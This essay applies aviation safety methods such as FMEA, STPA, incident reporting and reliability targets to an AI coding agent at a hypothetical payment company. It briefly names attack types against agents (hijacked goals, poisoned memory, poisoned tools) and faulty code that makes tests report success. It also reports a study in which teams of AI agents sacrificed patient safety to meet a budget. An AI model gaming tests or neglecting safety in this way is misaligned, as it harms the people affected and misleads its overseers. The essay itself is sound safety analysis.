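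The agent is harder to analyse because it can do more. Nobody can list everything it might do wrong if it can run any command on the company's machines. If it can only submit proposed changes, the list is short: no change, a faulty change, or a change that nobody asked for. The team can then assume the worst about the content of the change and concentrate on what the safeguards would let through. Narrow permissions therefore make the agent both safer and easier to analyse, and the company can decide on them before it starts the analysis.

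Once engineers have a short list of failure modes, they still have to work out the effects, and their expectations can be wrong even for conventional software. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) simulated 13 realistic software faults in an electric bicycle, and in five cases the effect differed from what the engineers had expected. There is little reason to expect better predictions for an AI agent, whose response to a bad document may depend on the wording of the request. The payment company can treat its effects column as a set of predictions and test them. It could put the old refund policy into a copy of its document store, file twenty differently worded requests on a test system, and count how many of the resulting changes get past the reviewer and the tests.

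## Where the list of failure modes comes from

A company can test only the failure modes that somebody has written down. The payment company's team filled its first six rows by thinking about its own system. Aviation engineers do this too, but they also have decades of records of what went wrong on other aircraft.

### What feeds an aviation catalogue

Some of these records are failure counts for parts such as pumps and valves. The FAA warns that such data are rarely precise enough for accurate probabilities, so engineers have to allow for the uncertainty conservatively. Engineers can also use experience with similar equipment as a guide to how a part fails, if they account for differences in design and use.

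Accident investigations provide details that accident counts alone do not. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends specialist teams and publishes what they find. By law, US airlines must also tell the FAA about certain problems, such as fires in flight or a loss of braking force, even if nobody was hurt. Manufacturers must likewise report dangerous defects in their products.

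None of this captures a mistake that did no damage and only the crew knows about. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

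The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" it, as the FAA put it in a passage quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. An analyst reads each report, removes anything that could identify the sender and, if the hazard seems to need fixing, alerts an organisation with the authority to act.

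By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and sent 36 alerts. NASA does not verify the reports (NASA ASRS, *ASRS Database Online*), so the organisations that receive the alerts have to investigate. Some reports have led to lasting changes. For example, ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

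*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) relays the view that shared databases account for much of the improvement in commercial aviation's safety. That is plausible but hard to test, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA's ASRS acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its reports prevented.

### One report through the loop

ASRS refers problems to others, whereas a company that uses a FRACAS, the procedure for recording failures and fixing their causes, keeps each problem open until staff have checked that the fix works.

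Suppose a customer complains that a refund was £5 too small. Support staff record the complaint, and an engineer traces the error to a change the agent made to the refund code in June. The engineer sees in the log that the agent had retrieved last year's refund policy. The worksheet already lists this failure mode, with expiry dates on policy pages as the control. The old page had expired on time and an employee had deleted it, but the search tool uses its own copy of the documents, which it refreshes only once a month, and that copy still included the page.

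The company has found a cause that its worksheet lacked. It sets the tool to refresh its copy whenever a page expires, then resubmits the June request on a test system to confirm that the agent finds the current policy. Staff add the new cause to the worksheet and search the copy for other deleted pages. They close the report only after spending the next few months comparing how often the agent used superseded documents before and after the repair.

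The engineer could find the cause only because the log recorded what the agent had retrieved. Without that record, the engineer would have had only the wrong code and might have been tempted to conclude that the model made a mistake. Pan and colleagues recommend logs that link each task to the system's configuration, the information retrieved, the tools used, the permissions checked, any human intervention and the repair.

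A human approver who spots the wrong refund before release has information as useful as the customer's, and the company gets it before anyone loses money. But an approver who nearly missed the mistake may not report it if doing so brings a reprimand. Aviation's non-punitive rule applies here unchanged.

### Public catalogues of AI failures

One company sees only a small share of the ways agents fail. It can learn about others from several public catalogues, which differ in what they record.

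The AI Incident Database collects public reports, largely from the news media, of harms and near harms involving AI. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018 and modeled it partly on aviation's records. Some entries carry labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which covers what a system was for, how its developers built it and which technical causes probably contributed to the failure.

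MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS grew out of a list that MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Microsoft also has a taxonomy of failure modes in agents, which covers both safety and security. In December 2025, OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, published a list of ten leading risks for agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and cascading failures.

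| Catalogue | Records | Maintainer | Latest version or size | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms that became public | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 | Unpublished failures, most technical detail, and the amount of use |
| GMF taxonomy | Known and potential technical causes of some of those incidents | Nikiforos Pittaras | Its commonest known cause, failure to generalise, covers 68 incidents | Organisational causes |
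| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, case studies and countermeasures | MITRE | 170 techniques and 57 case studies in 2026 | Failures without an attacker |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Safety and security failure modes of agents | Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to test them | Version 2.0, June 2026 | How often each one happens |
| OWASP's list for agents | Leading security risks of agents | OWASP | Ten entries | Anything outside the top ten |

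The GMF taxonomy comes closest to the "cause" column of an FMEA, but its causes are mostly experts' inferences. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. Annotators therefore mark each label as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning probable. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". Annotators also consult the labels on similar past incidents, which saves work but could let an early mistake spread to later entries.

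The labelled incidents also reflect an earlier period of AI. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF* figures, the most common known technology is object detection in images, with 74 incidents. The most common known goals are driving and face recognition, and writing code is not among the top five. The payment company would find little in these incidents about agents that change software.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) covers newer systems. It classified 499 public incidents and traced most of them to the way people used the technology. A worksheet that lists only broken parts would miss those incidents. The payment company could add rows for its own staff's requests, such as a request to change the payroll system, where nobody has tested the agent.

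ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade, "feasible", means a technique has worked in a research setting, and the highest means attackers have used it in a real incident. A company with little time can therefore begin with the techniques attackers have already used. The catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, or 112 in all, and EC-Council, a training body for security staff, gives the current total as 170. Cunningham (2026) of MITRE attributes recent additions to work with industry, so some of the growth probably comes from better cataloguing rather than new attacks. One technique added in February 2026, according to the unofficial guide *MITRE ATLAS*, is publishing poisoned tools for agents to install. The payment company should add a row for this technique if its agent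 can choose its own tools.

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* reports that the company's staff produced the first edition by carrying out an FMEA of existing agents and agents they expected to exist. Other companies can use the result as a list of failure modes to consider in their own analysis.

### What companies must report

Aviation's list of failure modes depends partly on legal duties to report incidents, and AI developers now have a few such duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, including from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties cover only the most serious cases. If the payment company charged thousands of customers twice,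 the California law would not require it to report the error.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, adds that nobody has built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and open a path to federal reporting.

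Companies know the most about their own failures, but they have a strong reason not to publish them. McGregor explains that plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find frank written accounts of how a product harmed someone. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and governments to start with security incidents, which they already have experience collecting. That seems realistic, but it would miss failures such as an agent misreading a refund policy, which harms customers without any security breach. ASRS addresses pilots' fear of punishment by removing names from reports. Doing the same for AI companies would help less, because a detailed account of a product's failure may identify its maker anyway.

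### Counts and rates

Even a good collection of incidents does not show how often AI fails. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. AI use also grew enormously in those years. The OECD, which runs a separate monitor with about 17,600 incidents and hazards drawn from the news, reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. News coverage is a poor measure of use, but the comparison shows that a trend can reverse when incidents are measured as a share instead of a count.

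The number of recorded incidents also depends on where editors look. The database added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. In the earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), its editor, Daniel Atherton, described concentrated searches of Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. The later batch included a large group from Kosovo. In the later *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos there led him to search back through the local press, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

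Analysts turn a count of failures into a rate by dividing it by *exposure*, the amount of use during which the failures could have happened. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with self-driving cars on public roads in California, where companies had to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies reported 479 disengagements.

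Waymo had the most, with 224, and Zoox had only 58. But Waymo drove far more, and its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. To see whether each company was improving, Pan and colleagues fitted this model to the monthly figures:

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + β × month)

Here α sets the company's starting rate. Each month the rate is multiplied by exp(β), so a negative β means fewer disengagements per mile over time. The intervals below are based on the published standard errors of β.

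| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's interval needed a correction because its monthly disengagement counts varied more than the simplest version of the model assumes. That version treats disengagements as independent, so the counts should vary only by chance. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times what chance would produce. This is called *overdispersion*, and it can arise when failures cluster, for example because a company moves its cars to harder streets for a month. Clustered events provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the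 square root of 2.03, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016.

Before the correction, Waymo's estimate of β was −0.021, nearly twice its standard error, which looked like weak evidence of improvement. After the correction, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that it was right to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction. Zoox had driven too little for its flat trend to mean much.

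These figures still do not rank the companies by safety. The count leaves out dangerous behavior by the car when nobody takes over, and it rises when a cautious driver takes over early. The model also does not account for differences between vehicles and routes.

The payment company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it finds six faulty changes in March and nine in April. If the agent submitted 300 changes in March and 900 in April, the fault rate fell from 2% to 1%. If five of April's nine faults came from one outdated policy page on one afternoon, the company learns little more from those five than it would from one. The best measure of exposure also depends on the failure. For example, the company could count wrong refunds per submitted change and wrong tool choices per tool call.

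Public AI catalogues cannot support this calculation because they record failures but not exposure, meaning how much the systems were used. Pan and colleagues found no public repository that records agents' failures in the field along with exposure, versions and tools. Aviation's voluntary reports have a similar limit. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers business aviation, concludes that its reports show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

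### Why the list stays incomplete

Aviation engineers do not expect their lists to be complete, because an FMEA usually covers only the dominant failure modes. In the FAA's example, the entry "loss of command signal" may stand for failures in any of the components that produce, process or carry the signal. An entry such as "the agent writes faulty code" covers even more kinds of failure. Most faulty code might fail a test, but a rare kind might also make the test report success, and the company could easily overlook it because most of its records would describe the common kinds.

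Failure modes are harder to list for an AI system than for a hydraulic valve because new abilities bring new ways to fail. If the payment company lets its agent keep notes from one task to the next, a false note about currency conversion could corrupt changes for months. The earlier agent could not fail this way because it could not keep notes.

Microsoft's taxonomy shows how quickly a list of failure modes can become outdated. The first edition, in April 2025, tried to cover future agents as well as existing ones. Fourteen months later, after a year of testing deployed agents by attacking them, Microsoft (2026) added seven categories. It attributes the update partly to the sudden popularity of open-source software for building agents, such as OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026. Aviatrix, a security vendor, also points to the spread of a common standard for connecting agents to tools,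 for which researchers reported 99 vulnerabilities in 2025. A company that copied the first edition in 2025 and never updated its copy would now be missing seven categories, though the additions do not discredit the first edition.

An incomplete catalogue can still prevent repeats. One airline already knew about the misunderstanding that led to the crash of TWA 514, and a record that reached the other airlines might have prevented the crash. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database published a case study on preventing repeats by matching past incidents to planned uses of AI. The payment company can also turn each relevant incident into a test that every new version of its agent has to pass.

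Staff can also estimate roughly how much the catalogue is missing by noting whether each new failure fits an existing row. If eight of the last ten failures needed new rows, the list is plainly immature. If all ten fitted, the list probably covers the common failures, though ten ordinary failures are little evidence that it covers a rare catastrophic one.

The FAA tells manufacturers to build in extra caution when a new kind of system has little service history, and lets them relax it based on later experience, for example by checking a part less often. The payment company could start by requiring two approvers for every change, then require only one for low-risk changes once it has a long enough record. It should not relax anything merely because the worksheet has no new entries, since staff may have stopped reporting.

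### Expiry dates and retest triggers

A failure mode on the list can have the wrong scores because the evidence behind them came from an older system. To address this in aviation, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how a change to a certified aircraft affects the existing safety analysis. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still holds, or a new programme of work.

For AI, Pan and colleagues call for a record and a retest of the affected parts after every change, including changes to prompts, policies and workflows. In practice, each row of the worksheet needs a note of the versions behind its evidence. The payment company might set these triggers:

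| Change | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| New version of the base model | Every row for the agent and for a reviewer built on the same model; repeat all their tests |
| Edited prompt | The rows for the model that reads it, including failures that the edit was not meant to affect |
| New or altered tool | New rows for the tool, and existing rows in which the agent picks the wrong one |
| Changed policy document | Requests that depend on the policy, and the expected answers in the automatic tests |
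| Wider permissions | The final effects of every row for the agent, because the same mistake can now reach further |

Triggers work only if the company knows that something has changed. A supplier may update a base model without changing the model's name, or a colleague may edit a shared document. The company can ask its supplier for a fixed version and keep a history of its documents. It can also run the same small set of tasks every night and investigate when the results change. This check will miss changes that affect only unusual requests.

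Frequent changes also make rates harder to estimate. If the company replaces the base model every two months, it never gathers a long record for any one version. Pooling the records gives more data but requires assuming that the versions fail in similar ways. Pan and colleagues suggest including the version in the statistical model and treating each update as a repair whose effect engineers measure. They would apply the same rule to an AI system that modifies itself. Each change it keeps would get a version number, independent tests and a before-and-after comparison, and a person would have to confirm any change with serious consequences.

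## Accidents in which no part has failed

Each row of the payment company's worksheet starts with a part that fails. Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who criticised the Swiss cheese model, objects that in many accidents involving modern systems, every part does what its designers specified and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expect such signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified.

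The maintenance assistant in Pan and colleagues' example, which passes on a superseded procedure, can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the factory keeps the old version on file for its auditors, and that version best matches the technician's question. The search tool, the model and the technician then each do what they were asked to do, but nobody was responsible for checking that the procedure was still in force.

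Leveson traces the problem to *decomposition*, in which engineers study the parts separately and then combine the results. This works if parts behave the same alone as they do together, if no feedback loops connect them, and if engineers can examine their interactions two at a time. Hydraulic valves meet these conditions better than software does. The FAA's terminology already covers the cause of the lander's loss, which was an error in the requirements. But Leveson objects that a worksheet of failed parts gives engineers little help in finding such errors beforehand.

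### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. A *controller* is a person, team or program that directs something else by sending commands, or *control actions*, and receives *feedback* about their effects. Analysts look for ways the commands could lead to harm, even if nothing has broken. The payment company could apply the four steps to the permission gate's command to release a change to the live system.

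First, the company names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A *hazard* here is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under the worst outside conditions. One loss is money that nobody can recover, and one hazard is that the live software pays out more than the company owes. Inverting the hazard gives a *safety constraint*: the live software must never pay out more than the company owes. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming parts at this stage, because analysts who write "the tests fail" can easily overlook causes unrelated to the tests.

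Next, the company draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what directs what and what feedback comes back. Employees direct the agent through their requests. The gate directs the live system by releasing changes. The reviewer, the tests and the approver each send the gate a verdict. Staff learn how the live system is behaving from error logs and complaints.

In the third step, analysts look for conditions in which each control action would be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four possibilities, which apply to the release command as follows:

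| How a command can be unsafe | "Release this change" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The gate holds back an urgent repair while the live software overpays refunds |
| A controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The gate releases a change that passed its tests on an older version of the software |
| Wrong time or order | The gate releases a new refund page before the change that the page depends on |
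| Wrong duration | The gate stops a gradual release halfway, so two versions handle the same payments |

The last step is to work out *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Here is one for the change that passed its tests on an older version. On Monday morning the live software stores amounts in dollars. Two employees file requests, and two copies of the agent work on them at the same time. One copy switches the storage to cents and correctly updates all the existing code that reads the amounts. The other adds a button for instant refunds, which reads the amounts as dollars because the live software stores them that way. Both changes pass the review, the tests and the approver. The gate releases the switch to cents at three o'clock and the refund button at four. A customer owed $20 now has 2,000 on record, and the button pays out $2,000.

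None of the six worksheet rows covers this case. The tests ran properly, the reviewer and the approver were right about each change, and the gate released only changes that all three had passed. The cause is missing feedback. The gate has no record of the version on which each change passed. The company can fix this by releasing changes one at a time and rerunning the tests each time on the exact combination about to go live.

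Leveson and Thomas also ask how a safe command could go wrong between being issued and being carried out. For example, the gate might release two changes in the right order, but a slow server might install them in the wrong order.

### Could an FMEA have found it?

Defenders of FMEA can reply that a better worksheet would have included this hazard. If the team had described the gate's function as "release only changes tested on the current version", releasing the refund button would have counted as a failure. In an *interface FMEA*, engineers give the connections between parts their own rows, and one of those rows could easily list "the test result refers to an old version". Process FMEA, which Schmitt and colleagues applied to training, can cover handovers between people. The dispute is over which method leads engineers to think of the problem in time.

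Direct comparisons of STPA with older methods have had mixed results. Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they wrote the handbook for STPA, and one comparison by other researchers had a different result. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. In the paper's table matching the two sets, 11 of the STPA hazards have no FMEA counterpart, and eight of the FMEA hazards have no STPA counterpart.

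The FMEA had rows for interfaces, and two of the hazards found only in the FMEA involved switching between automatic and manual braking, the kind of interaction that STPA is supposed to reveal. The STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience and the STPA analyst had five years of research experience, so some of the differences may come from the analysts.

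An MIT team reanalysed the wheel-brake example in SAE's aircraft guidelines. According to a passage quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, the team concluded that STPA identifies hazards the guidelines' process omits, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Ladkin (2014) replied on the list, agreeing that engineers need better methods but wary of generalising from one worked example.

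Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) made the closest comparison for AI in *Beyond the ML Model*. They used both methods on software that generates images from text, after holding workshops with 15 artists and interviewing eight people who had worked on such models.

| What they analysed | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22, e.g. a filter for non-English text removes new English words | 22, e.g. one team gives another its filtering requirements too late |
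| Combining the model with content filters | 14, e.g. a filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | 16, e.g. new filters are not ready for the launch |
| An artist's use of the product for a client | 11, e.g. the artist picks an image that could harm the audience | 9, e.g. the client states the requirements late |

Each method produced 47 entries, and each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. The equal totals are not very informative, because the lists were not meant to be complete and the same person led the work with both methods. The examples are more informative, and show that FMEA was thorough about the steps of a process, while STPA also identified problems between teams. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting with STPA, since it is often harder to change how a system's parts interact than to change one part.

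Mylius reports that two engineers at Google, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in existing services. Doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". STPA can evidently be worth the effort, though an FMEA might have found some of the same defects.

The payment company has reason to use both methods, with FMEA for its parts and STPA for the commands and information that pass between them. STPA has no scoring step, but each result traces back to a loss, and the company can rank the losses.

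### STPA for AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned STPA into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guide for AI teams with no training in system safety. They developed it on three cases: a model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generation for video storyboards. STPA's four steps needed few changes. Analysts had to consider more kinds of loss, such as loss of privacy or creativity, and had trouble drawing a boundary around the model because developers do not control what it learns.

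In the control diagram for the sepsis case, the alarm is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The payment company should likewise ask whether its approver may refuse a change that has a clean verdict from the reviewer model. The approver officially controls the release, but if managers expect a signature on every such change, the model is in effect making the decision.

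*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user adds a private medical appointment, the agent moves a work meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools both work correctly. The analysis leads to two rules: an email must not contain details that its recipient has no right to see, and the agent must email every attendee after changing an event.

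A separate program would check each tool call against these rules, so safety would not depend on the agent following them. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a mathematical model of the system. An automatic search quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. It found none when the rules were added, though it covered only limited sequences of steps. They had not yet built the checking program for real agents, and it would work only if the data carried correct privacy labels.

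Other researchers have applied STPA to the most capable models. Mylius notes that the developers of these models mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is hard to satisfy because the developer needs reliable feedback about those capabilities, and each new version may change them. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. One hazard is that such a tool emails a report with unresolved errors.

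*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the method suits systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume that any system that passes it is safe.

### Whether safeguards can cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more pessimistically in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems combine two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a university is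 complex but loosely coupled, so its problems seldom become disasters. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, adopts Perrow's term "system accidents" for accidents of this kind and argues that traditional methods do not capture them adequately.

In such a system, a new safeguard adds parts and connections, so it can also cause new accidents. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software prevented pilots from using the thrust reversers in flight, because reversers are meant to slow an aircraft after landing. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid instead of spinning normally, so the software did not detect the landing. It kept the reversers off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

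The payment company could cause a similar accident by adding a program that restores the previous version of its software whenever errors rise. If errors rise just after the switch to cents, the program restores software that reads every stored amount as dollars, and every payment becomes a hundred times too large.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley reached a more hopeful conclusion. From the 1980s they studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. People in these *high-reliability organisations* train constantly, check one another's work, report their own mistakes and let whoever knows most decide. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can halt operations.

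The disagreement is hard to settle because a good record does not rule out a rare disaster, and Perrow's supporters can always say that a system without one has not run for long enough. In practice the two views are closer than they look, because letting any sailor stop operations on a flight deck makes it less tightly coupled. The payment company can loosen its own coupling by releasing each change to a few customers first and waiting a day before releasing it to the rest.

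The political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two schools using near-accidents with nuclear weapons, later pointed out that redundancy can also backfire when people check less carefully because they know others are checking.

### Teams of agents that leave safety to one another

AI agents seem to do this too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the pattern in its title across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coder agents, for each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. The manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

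In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, the agents had to fall short of at least one goal.

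Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

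Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. They tended to stay within their assigned modules, so a coder could follow its instructions while the whole program became unsafe. Across the five models, the single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than the team, or 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and fixing.

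That supports the explanation without proving it, because runs with more testing may also have differed in other ways. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team:

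| Arrangement | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each module, with or without instructions to focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole program | No reliable improvement |
| Coders report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| All agents share a group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
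| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Matched the single agent with all five models |

The combination was also the most reliable arrangement on the news task, although the Opus 4.6 team still scored 8 points below the single agent. In a separate test on consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than the single agent.

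These results are a reason for the payment company not to rely on adding more reviewers. It would probably do better to make one agent or person responsible for the safety of the whole change once it is live. But letting this safety lead change any file conflicts with keeping the agents' permissions narrow. The company could instead let the lead test the combined software and block a release, as a sailor can halt operations on a flight deck, but not edit any files. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version, so the company would have to try it on a test system first.

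## How rare is rare enough, and how it can be shown

Suppose the payment company makes one agent responsible for testing each combined change and blocking unsafe releases, and 300 changes then go through without a serious failure. A system that fails on average once in every hundred changes would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record. Whether that failure rate is tolerable depends on how bad the failure is, and aviation has numerical limits for failures of different severity.

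### The number behind "extremely improbable"

The FAA gives each of its frequency words a range of average probabilities per flight hour. A manufacturer calculates this average by dividing the number of times it expects a failure condition to occur, over the lives of all aircraft of the type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The last column below assumes an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

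| Class | Frequency word | Highest average probability per flight hour | At that limit, one aircraft would average one occurrence in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No limit | No limit | – |
| Minor | Probable | About 10⁻³ | 4 months |
| Major | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ | 33 years |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ | 3,300 years |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ | 330,000 years |

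The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total by adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

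The requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is thus one share of a budget that rests on two rough estimates. It is less extreme than it looks, because fleets fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

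Engineers calculate such a rate from the failure rates of parts that fail more often, because nobody tests an aircraft for long enough to observe it. If each of two hydraulic systems fails about once in 100,000 hours, a rate that service records can show, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, provided that they fail independently. A shared cause that disables both once in 10 million hours would make the true chance about a thousand times higher.

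The FAA warns manufacturers not to rely on calculated probabilities alone. A result of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies whatever the result. For some equipment, such as emergency lighting, the FAA does not use a probability at all. Evacuations differ so much that nobody can say how likely a given lighting failure is to matter, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. That precedent is useful for AI, where sensible probabilities are often just as hard to estimate.

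### What to count instead of flight hours

An hour suits an aircraft, which is at risk for as long as it flies. It suits an AI agent less well, because an agent may do nothing all morning and then make 200 changes before lunch. Counting changes or tool calls, as before, solves that problem. Littlewood and Strigini list four ways to state a reliability requirement, and the payment company could use all of them:

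| Measure | When it fits | Use at the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour | The system is continuously in control of something dangerous | Wrong amounts sent by the live payment software |
| Probability of failure on demand | The system acts only when something else has gone wrong | Faulty changes that the reviewer passes |
| Probability of finishing without failure | The task has a natural beginning and end | One change, from request to release |
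| Availability | The harm grows with the length of an outage | Time during which customers cannot pay |

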